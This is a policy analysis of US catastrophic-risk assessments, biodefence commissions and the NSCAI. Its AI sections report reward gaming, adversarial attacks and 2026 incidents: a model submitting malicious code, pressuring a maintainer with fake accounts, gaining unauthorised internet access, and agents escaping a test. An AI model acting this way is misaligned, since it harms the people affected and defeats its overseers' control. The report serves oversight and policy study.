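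Willis and colleagues expected natural pandemics to remain a greater danger than engineered pathogens for the next decade. Over thirty years, or by 2100, they thought scientists would probably overcome many of the current obstacles to engineering a pathogen, and that the two dangers could become roughly equal. Congress had asked about thirty years, so the ten-year forecast alone understates the concern about engineered pathogens.

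The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment found little precedent for a pandemic that threatened human existence. Its example was a disease that infected a quarter of the world's population and killed a tenth of those infected. About 200 million people would die, which would be a catastrophe but not extinction. The toll depends on the two assumed rates, and if half the world caught a disease that killed 30% of its victims, 1.2 billion would die. Past outbreaks are also a poor guide to a pathogen designed to be worse than natural ones, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledged about their own figures.

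Published estimates of the extinction risk differ widely. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 30. Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculated a yearly extinction risk from biological warfare of 1 in 2 million, or 1 in 20,000 over a century. The three estimates cover different events, so they conflict less than they appear to, but the wide range helps explain why the analysts did not choose one.

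### Artificial intelligence

Willis and colleagues argued that AI differs from the other hazards because it has no physical effect of its own. They said it could make nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage and the breakdown of institutions more likely or more severe, either because people used it to cause harm or because it pursued something other than what its users wanted.

They explained the second possibility with examples from research. Developers train a system to score well on a measurable goal, which may not fully capture what they want. In a 2017 experiment, researchers rewarded a robot when a human observer thought it had grasped a ball. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Systems can also fail in conditions unlike those in their training, and attackers can exploit such weaknesses. Researchers once caused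 a vehicle's vision system to miss a stop sign by putting stickers on the sign. People often cannot tell how a system reached an answer, so they may notice an error late and find it hard to correct.

The analysts then traced how such failures could affect other risks. They thought an AI system was unlikely to launch a nuclear weapon on its own. They considered it more likely that software advising a leader would wrongly report an incoming attack and the leader would order retaliation. A government might also start a war because it overestimated AI's ability to find and destroy an enemy's weapons. In finance, they pointed to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of faulty software. That software was far simpler than modern AI, but the case shows how quickly an automated error can cause damage.

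For AI and biological weapons, Willis and colleagues relied partly on a 2023 RAND study. In that study, a language model discussed possible pathogens and proposed a cover story for obtaining one, but made mistakes about which to choose and how to make a weapon. They concluded that knowledge alone was not enough, because an attacker would still need equipment and practical skill. This was a reasonable conclusion about the models of 2023, but those models' mistakes are weak evidence about what AI will be able to do over thirty years.

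The assessment was much more dismissive of the possibility that AI could escape human control. It saw "no compelling evidence" that this could happen within thirty years and called such scenarios "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles". Yet it also described the likelihood of an AI catastrophe as deeply uncertain and found little evidence of any kind for assessing it. Evidence that poor does not support much reassurance. Elsewhere, the assessment itself warned against treating low confidence as low probability.

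The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment does report surveys about the danger from AI. In 2022, 559 machine learning researchers gave a median probability of 5% that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. The median was also 5% in 2016, and 2% in a similar survey in 2019. In another study, 80 people, 32 of them AI experts, put the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2050 at 5%. Many of the 80 had studied existential risk, which may have raised the figure. These surveys are not strong evidence, because knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert in forecasting its effects on society. But a median of 5% is hard to reconcile with calling the danger a thought exercise.

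The analysts recommended developing safer AI systems, keeping people in charge of important decisions, monitoring systems in use and retaining the ability to withdraw them. They also listed a pause in development until safety measures had caught up. They marked the entry for response and recovery "not applicable" because nobody could say how an AI catastrophe would unfold. This reasoning is less convincing for the dangers they considered most likely, since a pandemic that AI had helped someone cause would require the same hospitals and vaccines as any other.

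### What has overtaken the AI chapter

The policy section went out of date fastest. The analysts described the European Union's AI Act as a proposal, but it had entered into force in August 2024, about three months before they published. Much of their account of American policy concerned President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to share safety test results with the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

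The technology has changed even more. Willis and colleagues wrote mainly about systems that answer questions or make predictions, and gave GPT-4 as an example of a large language model. By 2026 companies were selling agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Willis and colleagues also left open whether a lack of data and computing power would slow progress. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used OpenAI's records to calculate that the error in OpenAI models' text predictions had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years.

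The 2024 Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment discussed cyberattacks on infrastructure mainly as something people would do, sometimes by tampering with AI systems. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The models had advantages, including extra access from a setup error and no defenders to stop them, but the test still showed an ability that the 2024 report had not considered.

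There is now also direct evidence of models acting in ways their operators did not want. The analysts had said the argument lacked such observations of real systems. During a British test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Neither incident was close to a global catastrophe or establishes that AI will escape control within thirty years.

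The assessment's central idea, examining how AI affects other dangers, is still one of the most practical ways for a government to plan, and the British register now treats AI in much the same way. The ten-year cycle is the greater problem. It is adequate for asteroids but too slow for AI, and the next report is not due until December 2033. British officials, by contrast, can revise a risk whenever the evidence changes.

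### Climate change and the question of extinction

The climate chapter was more reassuring than much of the public debate. Willis and colleagues reported that, under current policies and commitments, warming this century had a 73% chance of being between 2 and 3°C, a 19% chance of being between 3 and 4°C and about a 1% chance of exceeding 4°C. They considered warming of around 2°C catastrophic for some places but not for the world as a whole. They found a wider catastrophe more plausible above 4°C, but said it was not clear that even this would threaten civilisation or human existence.

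This differed from what other parts of the government had said. Lloyd Austin, then the defence secretary, had called climate change an existential threat. The government's climate assessment used the same word for the danger to the culture and heritage of some communities, particularly Native American tribes. The disagreement is partly about definitions. The act counts only human extinction as existential, so the disappearance of a low-lying island state would not qualify.

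Two weeks after the report appeared, Pielke wrote that some of its conclusions were important and one was surprising. Willis and colleagues used several measures of catastrophe, including one from a paper for the United Nations that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. They noted that this definition seems to leave out gradual harm, such as the continuing damage from climate change, so they also considered effects on ecosystems, institutions and the quality of life. Whether climate change qualifies as a catastrophic risk therefore depends heavily on the measure used, but the finding on extinction does not.

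The best objection to the finding is that the worst outcomes would probably come from several failures at once. For example, drought might ruin harvests in several major farming regions, and the shortages might lead to migration and war. The report's estimates of the yearly chance of such harvest failures range from 0.25% to 50%, depending on the regions and crops. The analysts accepted that such chains of events could pose a catastrophic or existential risk, but thought researchers understood them too poorly to say how likely they were. The lack of evidence for extinction is therefore only a moderately good reason to think it will not happen.

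The evidence is still better than for some of the other hazards. Thousands of researchers have studied the effects of warming, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews their work, did not identify climate change as an existential risk to humanity in its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. The thirty-year horizon strengthens the conclusion, since the most extreme warming is especially unlikely by 2050. Climate change can deserve a large share of public money even if it does not threaten extinction. On the report's figures, warming above 4°C is about as likely this century as a supervolcanic eruption, and governments can do far more to prevent it.

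### What happened to the duties that followed

Congress wanted the first duty, the assessment, completed by 23 December 2023. RAND announced its report in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October 2024, more than ten months after the deadline. This was five days before a presidential election, and the people who had commissioned the work had less than three months to use it before a new administration took office.

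The assessment met only part of Congress's request. It included plain-language explanations, a forecast of the trend for the next decade and a full account of what limited the analysts' knowledge, but not the requested estimate of total risk. Congress had also asked for a comprehensive list of hazards, but the assessment covered only six and considered only two emerging technologies, AI and synthetic biology.

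The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment recommended that the United States and other countries use broader risk assessments, fund research, make plans where the evidence was good enough, cooperate internationally and prepare for uncertainty that research could not remove. These recommendations were too general to track easily, because none named an office, a budget or a date. The Lords committee's proposals were much easier both to reject and to follow up.

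When RAND published the assessment in October 2024, the government had not yet completed the strategy, the exercise or the later reports to Congress. Willis and colleagues described their work as a foundation for all three. The deadlines in the US Code give the government little reason to hurry. The annexes have no due date, and the exercise is due a year after they are finished, so the Secretary can postpone the exercise and the report on it by leaving the annexes unfinished. Even if officials had finished the annexes the day RAND published, the exercise would not have been due until late October 2025, and the report on it until a year later.

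The exercise should be easy to schedule, because the US Code already requires FEMA to hold national exercises at least every two years. Writing a strategy worth testing is harder, since it has to work when the usual sources of help have failed.

Changes at FEMA have made that harder. In January 2025 Trump created a council to review the agency and recommend reforms. In March he signed another order, which gave states, local governments and individuals a larger role in preparing for disasters. He also called for a national risk register to quantify the risks to American infrastructure, an approach closer to Britain's than to RAND's.

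Moving responsibility to the states may work well for ordinary floods and storms, where local officials know the area and can call on neighbours. But the act requires planners to assume that state and local governments are largely unable to function, so a federal agency would have to take over much of their work. With a smaller role, FEMA would have less capacity to do this and fewer people to write the strategy and run the exercise. Congress assigned these duties by law, so only Congress can remove them, and an executive order cannot. Congress could also set a deadline for the annexes, which would determine when the later steps are due.

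## American commissions on biological threats

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act by attaching it to the annual defence authorisation bill. Two American commissions on biology have had some of their recommendations enacted the same way. Former senior officials set up the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense in 2014, on their own initiative and with private money. Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), and some of its members are serving legislators. After five years, the private commission counted 3 of its 87 proposed actions as completed. NSCEB counted 26 provisions in law by June 2026, fourteen months after its main report. Comparing these counts overstates NSCEB's relative success, because a provision can become law long before anyone carries it out.

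| | Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | NSCEB |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Its founders appointed themselves in 2014 | Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022 |
| Members | Former legislators, cabinet secretaries and other officials | Serving legislators, with people from industry, academia and government |
| Money | Foundations, companies and universities | Public funds |
| Subject | Biological attacks, natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents | Biotechnology and national security, especially competition with China |
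| Main reports | 2015 and 2024 | April 2025 |

### The 2015 blueprint

The private commission, originally called the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, could not demand documents or a reply from the government, so its influence depended on the standing of its members. Joe Lieberman, a former senator, and Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, chaired it. Donna Shalala, a former health secretary, and Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader, were also members. The panel questioned experts at four day-long meetings and published its conclusions in October 2015.

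The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense found in *A National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2015) that the United States had no single leader, no comprehensive strategy and no complete budget for defending itself against biological threats. Capable people ran programmes in individual departments, but nobody directed the programmes as a whole. The commission's members called this lack of leadership the root cause of the country's vulnerability, and accepted some of the blame because they had held high office themselves.

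*A National Blueprint for Biodefense* contains 33 recommendations, divided into 87 actions to be completed within one, three or five years. They cover leadership, strategy, budgets, vaccines, hospitals, intelligence, laboratory security and the replacement of BioWatch, a network of detectors meant to give early warning of an airborne attack on a city.

### A national strategy

In May 2016 the Obama administration told Congress that a comprehensive biodefence strategy was unnecessary because several presidential directives already covered the subject, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Biodefense Indicators* (2016). The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2017 nevertheless required the departments of defence, health, homeland security and agriculture to write one, and the Trump administration published it in September 2018.

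The commission probably influenced this, since the White House had said it did not want the measure. One 2016 bill in Congress also followed the commission's blueprint closely and would have created the White House coordination council it proposed. But Congress did not adopt the whole design. The commission wanted the vice president to direct the strategy, while the act gave the task to four departments.

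The result was weaker than the commission had requested. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021) describes an implementation plan that set goals without assigning responsibilities or deadlines. A proposal to correct this was due in late 2019, but the administration never released it. An assessment of all federal biodefence programmes, due by June 2019, reached the White House in December 2020, too late to guide spending on the pandemic.

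The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the strategy in February 2020. Its auditors thought the structure was promising but found that nobody had central authority to influence policy and make budget decisions across departments. This finding gives the commission's diagnosis independent support, since the office had not written the blueprint.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021, Congress told departments to add roles, responsibilities and goals to the biodefence plan. The Biden administration published a more detailed strategy and plan in 2022. In January 2023 the White House budget office reported that 16 departments and agencies had spent about $12 billion on biodefence in the previous fiscal year, but did not break the total down by department.

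The recommendation survived a change of president and improved, but the government never fully funded it. According to The Republic of Agora (2026), a site that republishes policy analysis, every administration since 1996 has published a plan for biological threats, but Congress has not fully funded any of them and no administration has fully carried one out.

### Leadership from the White House

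The commission's first recommendation was to put the vice president in charge of biodefence, with authority over departments' budgets. Its members argued that one department cannot give orders to another, and that only the vice president could act for the president under any administration. PA Times' *Coordinating Government between Public Health Emergencies* cites the precedent of Al Gore, who as vice president led a review of how the federal government worked.

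No president adopted the idea. The arrangements changed repeatedly instead, often during an outbreak or soon after one.

| President | Ordinary arrangement | During a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | A special assistant for health and biodefence, in a new Homeland Security Council | – |
| Barack Obama | Abolished that post after the 2009 influenza pandemic; later set up a directorate in the National Security Council | A temporary coordinator for Ebola |
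| Donald Trump, first term | Closed the directorate; the health secretary chaired a committee to carry out the strategy | The vice president led the response to COVID-19 |
| Joe Biden | Restored the directorate; Congress added a separate pandemic office | – |

Vice President Joe Biden met the commission in December 2015 and agreed that the White House could manage the threat better. The Obama administration considered the commission's proposal but chose a new senior director on the National Security Council staff instead. The commission seems to have been unsure who was in charge under Trump. Its 2021 report names the health secretary in one place and the national security adviser in another as the person chiefly responsible for carrying out the strategy.

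In February 2020 Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the response to COVID-19, which was a partial test of the commission's idea. The commission still called the federal response disorganised and contradictory. The episode shows that a vice president's rank does not by itself make departments work together, although the commission's members could reply that Pence took over late and had no authority over biodefence as a whole.

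The commission then asked for less. In 2021 it accepted that the National Security Council might be the second-best home for biodefence, and proposed a deputy national security adviser overseen by the vice president. By 2024 it wanted Congress to put the national security adviser in charge by law, with a deputy to do the daily work. The commission had written in 2021 that the national security adviser "has too much on their plate" to give biodefence sustained attention, so the new design depends heavily on the deputy.

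Congress did create one permanent structure, the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, in a spending act for fiscal 2023. The commission complained that dividing the work between this office and the restored directorate made it harder to carry out. The directorate also had no basis in law, so any later president could close it as Trump had.

### The commission's count of its results

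The commission has twice reported how many of its proposed actions the government had taken.

| Date of count | Actions counted | Completed | Partly done | Nothing done | Emergency measures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 46 with a one-year deadline | 2 | 17 | 27 | – |
| January 2021 | All 87 | 3 | 56 | 22 | 6 |

Both actions completed by 2016 were decisions by Congress to fund programs at the levels the commission recommended, one for a network of animal health laboratories and the other for grants to state and local health departments. The emergency measures in the second count, such as Pence's appointment, were responses to COVID-19 that the government might abandon once the pandemic was no longer a priority.

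The categories are broad. The commission rated the national strategy as partly done even though the plan assigned hardly any responsibilities. It rated an annual request for data on biodefence programmes as completed because a presidential memorandum required it, although the first assessment based on that data was about eighteen months late. The count also gives equal weight to every action, from issuing guidance to reorganising the White House.

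The commission has a stake in the scores it gives, since a poor score helps justify its continued work and a good one would please its donors. But it published its reasons for each rating, so readers can challenge them one by one. Other evidence of its impact is less informative. In an account of its early achievements, the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense (2019) credited the press conference that launched the blueprint with 129,462,196 "media impressions", which measure publicity, not its effect on policy.

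Its members have also claimed that COVID-19 would have been much less deadly in the United States if the government had promptly followed the commission's 2015 advice. That is plausible for some measures, such as larger stockpiles and a plan for distributing them, but nobody can test it. The commission was more careful in 2021 about the national strategy, its best-known success, writing that "we will never know" what fully carrying it out would have achieved.

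### The 2024 blueprint

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense rewrote its advice after the pandemic. The new edition, *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024), contains 36 recommendations and 185 actions, more than twice as many actions as the first edition. Both editions open with an imaginary attack using a modified Nipah virus, which kills 6,053 Americans in the first edition and at least 280,000 people in the second.

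The commission renewed several requests from 2015, including a full review of biodefence every four years and a replacement for BioWatch, which it now called "a waste of money". It also asked for research on reducing the spread of disease indoors, and repeated a 2021 proposal for a programme of vaccines, tests and protective equipment that it believed could end pandemics within ten years.

The commission's recommendations on deliberate misuse included screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, updating the rules for funding research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and overhauling the programme that regulates laboratories holding the deadliest ones. It also recommended that the government identify the risks of combining AI with the life sciences, develop a way to assess them and write a strategy to reduce them. The AI recommendation was a reasonable start in April 2024, but it left the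 choice of safeguards to the government.

The commissioners also wrote that a Dutch research group had made a bird flu virus transmissible between humans, but the experiment was on ferrets.

Very few of the 185 actions concern only the largest catastrophes. The commission defines a global catastrophic biological risk as one that could overwhelm all governments and the private sector, and says it could kill 100 million people or more. Yet its list also includes actions on school guidance, plant diseases and contamination from space. Most of these may be worthwhile, but the list is so long that a government can report progress on many items while neglecting the few that would matter most in an engineered pandemic.

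The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has since suggested that Congress hold hearings on all 36 recommendations, in *Proposed Congressional Hearings on the Recommendations of the 2024 National Blueprint* (2024). It also published *Battle Rattle*, a report on military biodefence, choosing proposals that the armed forces could adopt quickly. The Atlantic Council's *About the Commission* describes it as the only bipartisan body of former high-level policymakers to press for its biodefence recommendations in this way.

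### Who paid for the private commission

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that supports work on global catastrophic risks, reported that all the panel's early money came from the biodefence industry. By February 2015 the panel had raised about $125,000 of its expected $570,000 budget, and it had to delay its third meeting. Open Philanthropy then arranged a $300,000 grant. The budget included $196,000 for participants' fees, at about $8,000 to $10,000 per person per event, and slightly more for public relations firms than for staff salaries.

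The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Sponsors / Donors* page lists past donors including Emergent, SIGA and Bavarian Nordic, which sell drugs or vaccines for biological emergencies. It also lists the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), an industry body whose president, Jim Greenwood, was a member of the panel.

These donors had an interest in some of the recommendations. The commission has asked Congress for reliable funding over several years to buy vaccines and drugs for emergencies. It also wants to end the White House budget office's review of purchases under Project BioShield, the main federal programme for buying them. This might speed up purchases, but it would remove a check on what the government pays the companies. Manufacturers had much less to gain from the proposals on White House leadership and a national strategy.

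Further criticism concerns Robert Kadlec, the panel's founding staff director. Roll Call's *Trump health official's approach to contracts faces scrutiny* (2020) repeats a Washington Post report that Kadlec and Emergent's chief executive founded another biodefence company in 2012, and that Kadlec sold his share in 2015. Senator Warren's office (2025) alleged that he failed to disclose ties to Emergent's founder when he became a senior health official, and criticised contracts his office awarded to Emergent. These allegations concern his time in government and do not show that Emergent influenced the panel's advice. Kadlec had also left the panel before it published its blueprint.

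The commission has dealt with the problem mainly by disclosing its funders. It named its sponsors in an appendix to the 2015 blueprint and lists donors on its website, without giving amounts. It also came to rely much less on industry funding. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2022), Open Philanthropy had given it more than $13 million by August 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense General Support 2024* (2024) records a further $4.6 million.

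Relying on one large donor brings a different risk, because a commission that gets so much of its money from one source has a reason to share that source's priorities. Open Philanthropy said at the outset that it cared more than the panel did about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and less about agents such as anthrax that do not spread between people. That priority fits extreme risks better than a vaccine company's interests do.

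### The biotechnology commission's report

Congress set up NSCEB as an independent commission in the legislative branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). Its members included two senators and two representatives, from both parties, along with people from industry, academia and government. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, chaired it. The commission held more than 1,800 consultations and read both classified and public material.

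The main finding of NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (April 2025) was that the United States would lose its lead in biotechnology to China within three years unless the government acted urgently. The commission wanted to speed up American innovation and slow China's. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* points out that the commission had finished the report before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research funding and cut staff at the Food and Drug Administration. The forecast therefore did not account for some of the decisions most likely to affect American research.

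The report contains 49 recommendations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025). The commission asked the government to create a National Biotechnology Coordination Office and to spend at least $15 billion over five years, partly to attract private investment. Bio.News' *NCSEB report urges support in U.S. biotech competitiveness* reports that BIO, the industry body that had also given money to the private commission, welcomed the findings. Industry leaders on NSCEB helped write a report that recommended public money for their industry, so the conflict of interest that critics see in private funding can also arise in a commission that Congress creates.

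Dangerous uses of biology were a smaller part of the report. The commission asked Congress to direct the executive branch to promote safe, secure and responsible research. On AI, it mainly wanted to help scientists use the technology by creating a single point of access to high-quality biological data and setting standards to make the data suitable for training AI models. The private commission had treated AI combined with biology chiefly as a hazard. Better data could help researchers design vaccines, but some of the same data could help someone design a pathogen, so the two commissions' recommendations need to be carried out together.

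### What reached the defence acts

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so legislators can attach measures to it that might never get their own vote. NSCEB used this route even before its final report. Its *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024) describes measures for the Department of Defense that Congress enacted in December 2024, based on proposals the commission made in May.

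The act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, went further. *Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA* (Giordano, 2025) counted 17 new biotechnology provisions, covering research, strategy, supply chains, ethics and intelligence. They included a Biotechnology Management Office in the Department of Defense and new authority to fund industrial production, according to Mondaq's *BIOSECURE Act included in final draft NDAA compromise text*.

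The FY 2026 NDAA also included the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal agencies from contracting with "biotechnology companies of concern". The measure supports NSCEB's aim of slowing China down, but Goodwin's *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE Act Provisions and New Opportunities* (2025) notes that the House had argued over it for two years. The bill therefore predates NSCEB's April 2025 report, so its passage is weak evidence of the report's influence.

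In a newsletter, NSCEB (2026) reported that, as of 1 June, 36 of its recommendations had received bipartisan legislative action in at least one chamber. It also counted 29 bills and the 26 provisions in law, which reflected its recommendations "either in full or in part". One recommendation can lead to several provisions, so Congress did not necessarily adopt 26 of the 49 recommendations. NSCEB produced these figures itself, as the private commission did with its totals, and they don't measure what the provisions have achieved.

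Later that month, the armed services committees of both chambers added more biotechnology measures to their versions of the fiscal 2027 bill, according to NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026) and a second NSCEB announcement. The measures cannot become law until the full House and Senate agree on one text.

### Why some recommendations succeeded

Ready-made bills seem to help. The private panel's staff told Open Philanthropy that some politicians would do more about biosecurity if they had more help designing policy and drafting legislation. Turnover in Congress had left fewer members with staff who specialised in the subject. NSCEB provided this help, and its *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* matches amendments to its numbered recommendations. By contrast, RAND's general advice on catastrophic risk contained few proposals that legislators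 could vote on.

Having members in Congress probably helped even more, because sitting legislators, unlike retired ones, can introduce bills and offer amendments. Young introduced a bill to carry out the main recommendations. Breaking Defense reported that Ro Khanna, another NSCEB member, was the senior Democrat on a House subcommittee that passed four of the biotechnology provisions as amendments to the 2026 defence bill. But serving legislators are in a poor position to judge Congress itself. The private commission was freer to complain that 31 congressional committees oversaw parts of biodefence without a common agenda.

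Both commissions also planned to keep working after they reported. CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report* says that NSCEB intended to spend 18 months promoting its recommendations. The private commission has promoted its own for more than a decade. Its persistence helped with the national strategy, which Congress and two administrations improved in stages, but not with the vice president's role, which the commission requested for years and then dropped.

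The effects of a crisis are less reliable. COVID-19 led Congress to create a permanent pandemic office, but many of the emergency arrangements were temporary, and the White House had abolished its biodefence post after the previous pandemic. Six years after the coronavirus arrived, *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats* (Friedrichs, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) still recommended ways to reverse the decline of American biodefence.

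The commissions' subjects may explain their influence as much as their design does. NSCEB offered Congress a way to compete with China and support an American industry, which appeals to both parties. The private commission wanted presidents to reorganise their staff and Congress to pay for protection against events that might not happen for years. The defence bill is also better suited to measures for the Department of Defense. Khanna said that much remained to be done on matters belonging to other committees. Those matters include most of public health.

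NSCEB also had difficulty getting its proposed reorganisation adopted. A bill to create a National Biotechnology Coordination Office had sponsors from both parties, and commission members in each chamber pressed for it. But Congress left the office out of the 2026 defence act, and Stephanie Bice, an NSCEB member in the House, resubmitted the proposal as an amendment to the 2027 bill.

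## Reviews of AI hazards in the United States and Britain

Three years before it created NSCEB, Congress used the defence authorisation act to set up a similar body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). It published its final report in March 2021 and disbanded that October. Its members discussed several severe hazards but were more worried that the United States would lose a technological race with China. In Britain, two parliamentary committees reported on AI in the autumn of 2026, a few months after AI agents had escaped from a test and attacked another company. Both committees wanted new laws. The prime minister has indicated that international principles should come first.

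### The American commission

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, Congress told the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to consider how the United States could advance AI to meet its security and defence needs. The subjects Congress listed included American competitiveness and the risks of military AI, such as the danger that it could escalate a conflict.

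Senior members of congressional committees chose twelve of the fifteen commissioners, the defence secretary two and the commerce secretary one. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was the vice-chair. Other members included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; Andrew Moore of Google's cloud business; and Jason Matheny, who later became president of RAND. Ylli Bajraktari, who had worked at the Pentagon and the National Security Council, directed the staff.

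The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence at first met in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group in Washington, asked for its records and sued in September 2019. That December, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was a federal agency and had to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, a type of body that must hold open meetings. In June 2020 McFadden ruled that the commission was both. The public could therefore follow the last part of its work, but the commissioners had already sent Congress an interim report and their first set of recommendations.

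### Severe hazards and competition with China

NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) has sixteen chapters. One covers autonomous weapons and the risks of warfare with AI, and another covers how officials can judge whether to trust an AI system. The eight chapters in the second half are about winning the technology competition through research spending, skilled immigration, computer chips and similar measures. Much of the first half is about adopting AI faster, including a target for the armed forces to be ready to use it widely by 2025.

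The commissioners thought that commanders could use autonomous weapons lawfully if the systems were properly designed and tested and a human authorised their use. They opposed a worldwide ban because nobody could verify it and they did not expect Russia or China to comply. But they worried that opposing systems could interact in unexpected ways and escalate a crisis faster than leaders could follow, so they proposed talks with Russia and China about this danger.

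NSCAI recommended new ways to test AI systems, because software that learns from data can fail in conditions its testers never tried. It wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, to supply measures and tools for testing, and it wanted security agencies to attack their own systems to find weaknesses. It also warned that AI could help someone design a deadlier pathogen or speed up cyberattacks, so it recommended updating the national biodefence strategy and using AI to defend networks.

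Neither the commission nor the House of Lords committee that reported nine months later paid much attention to AI systems that might escape human control. The commission's advice on testing was also hard to reconcile with its timetable. If existing tests could not show that a learning system was safe, an army that hurried to adopt such systems by 2025 would probably have to use some before better tests existed.

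### The rule that only humans may authorise nuclear use

NSCAI asked the US government to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, to include this in its next review of nuclear policy, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. It described the rule as existing policy, so it was not asking for a change in practice.

In its *Nuclear Posture Review* of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The promise went further than NSCAI had asked, because it covered the information that reaches the president as well as the order. In October 2024 the White House also prohibited security agencies from using AI to remove the human from these steps.

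Some legislators wanted a rule that a later president could not drop. In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House introduced a bill to forbid spending federal money on a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 contains a weaker provision, a statement of policy that does not restrict spending or create a penalty. It says that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

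The agreement with China took longest, coming three years and eight months after NSCAI reported. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. On 16 November 2024 President Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima, and the White House announced that both had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no means of verification, and Russia did not join it.

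Few recommendations in these reviews have advanced as far as this one, which went from a public promise to a statute and an understanding with a rival. It is uncertain how much credit NSCAI deserves, since American officials already accepted the principle. Its advice to approach China about it was more original.

The rule also doesn't cover the danger that most concerned RAND's analysts, a leader who retaliates because of a false warning from AI. A human would have authorised that launch, so it would comply with the rule as NSCAI worded it. The 2022 policy deals with this problem better, but a person with only a few minutes to question a warning may not be much of a safeguard.

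### Other recommendations compared with the statutes

| NSCAI's recommendation | What Congress enacted |
|---|---|
| A national research resource, giving academics computing power and data for AI | A task force to plan it, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021 |
| A steering committee on emerging technology, led jointly by defence and intelligence officials | Permission for the defence secretary to create one, without shared leadership by the intelligence agencies |
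| A 40% tax credit for investment in chip manufacturing | A 25% credit in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, raised to 35% in 2025 |
| A National Technology Foundation | A technology directorate inside the existing National Science Foundation |
| $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026 | No funding on that scale |

NSCAI proposed the task force and the steering committee in earlier reports, and Congress passed both provisions shortly before the final report appeared. For each proposal in the table, Congress adopted either a smaller version or none of it.

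The chip measures also had the support of powerful manufacturers, who wanted the money, and a chip shortage during the pandemic had shown how much the country relied on foreign factories. NSCAI probably made the security argument more respectable, but Congress might well have acted without the commission. The proposal for research spending depended more on NSCAI. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators endorsed the $32 billion figure and credited it to NSCAI, but Congress still did not provide the money.

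### Commercial interests

Critics objected that the commissioners would benefit from their own advice. Catz, Jassy, Horvitz and Moore worked for the four companies that later shared a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion, and NSCAI had urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI and the computing it requires. In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt and organisations connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chair. Walter Shaub, a former head of the federal ethics office, told CNBC that this was a conflict of interest.

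Schmidt's spokesperson replied that he had followed the disclosure rules. Those rules did not require him to publish his filings, so readers of the report could not take his investments into account. A more general defence is that Congress wanted people who understood the technology, and in 2018 many of them worked for a few large companies.

The criticism applies to some recommendations more than others. Nobody on the commission stood to make money from the rule on nuclear weapons, but technology companies could expect to gain from higher federal spending on AI. The commissioners' interests may also help explain why they proposed few restrictions on private companies that develop advanced AI, although people without a stake in those companies might have done the same in 2021. After NSCAI closed, Schmidt funded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a new organisation led by Bajraktari,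 to continue the commission's work.

### The British call for an AI bill

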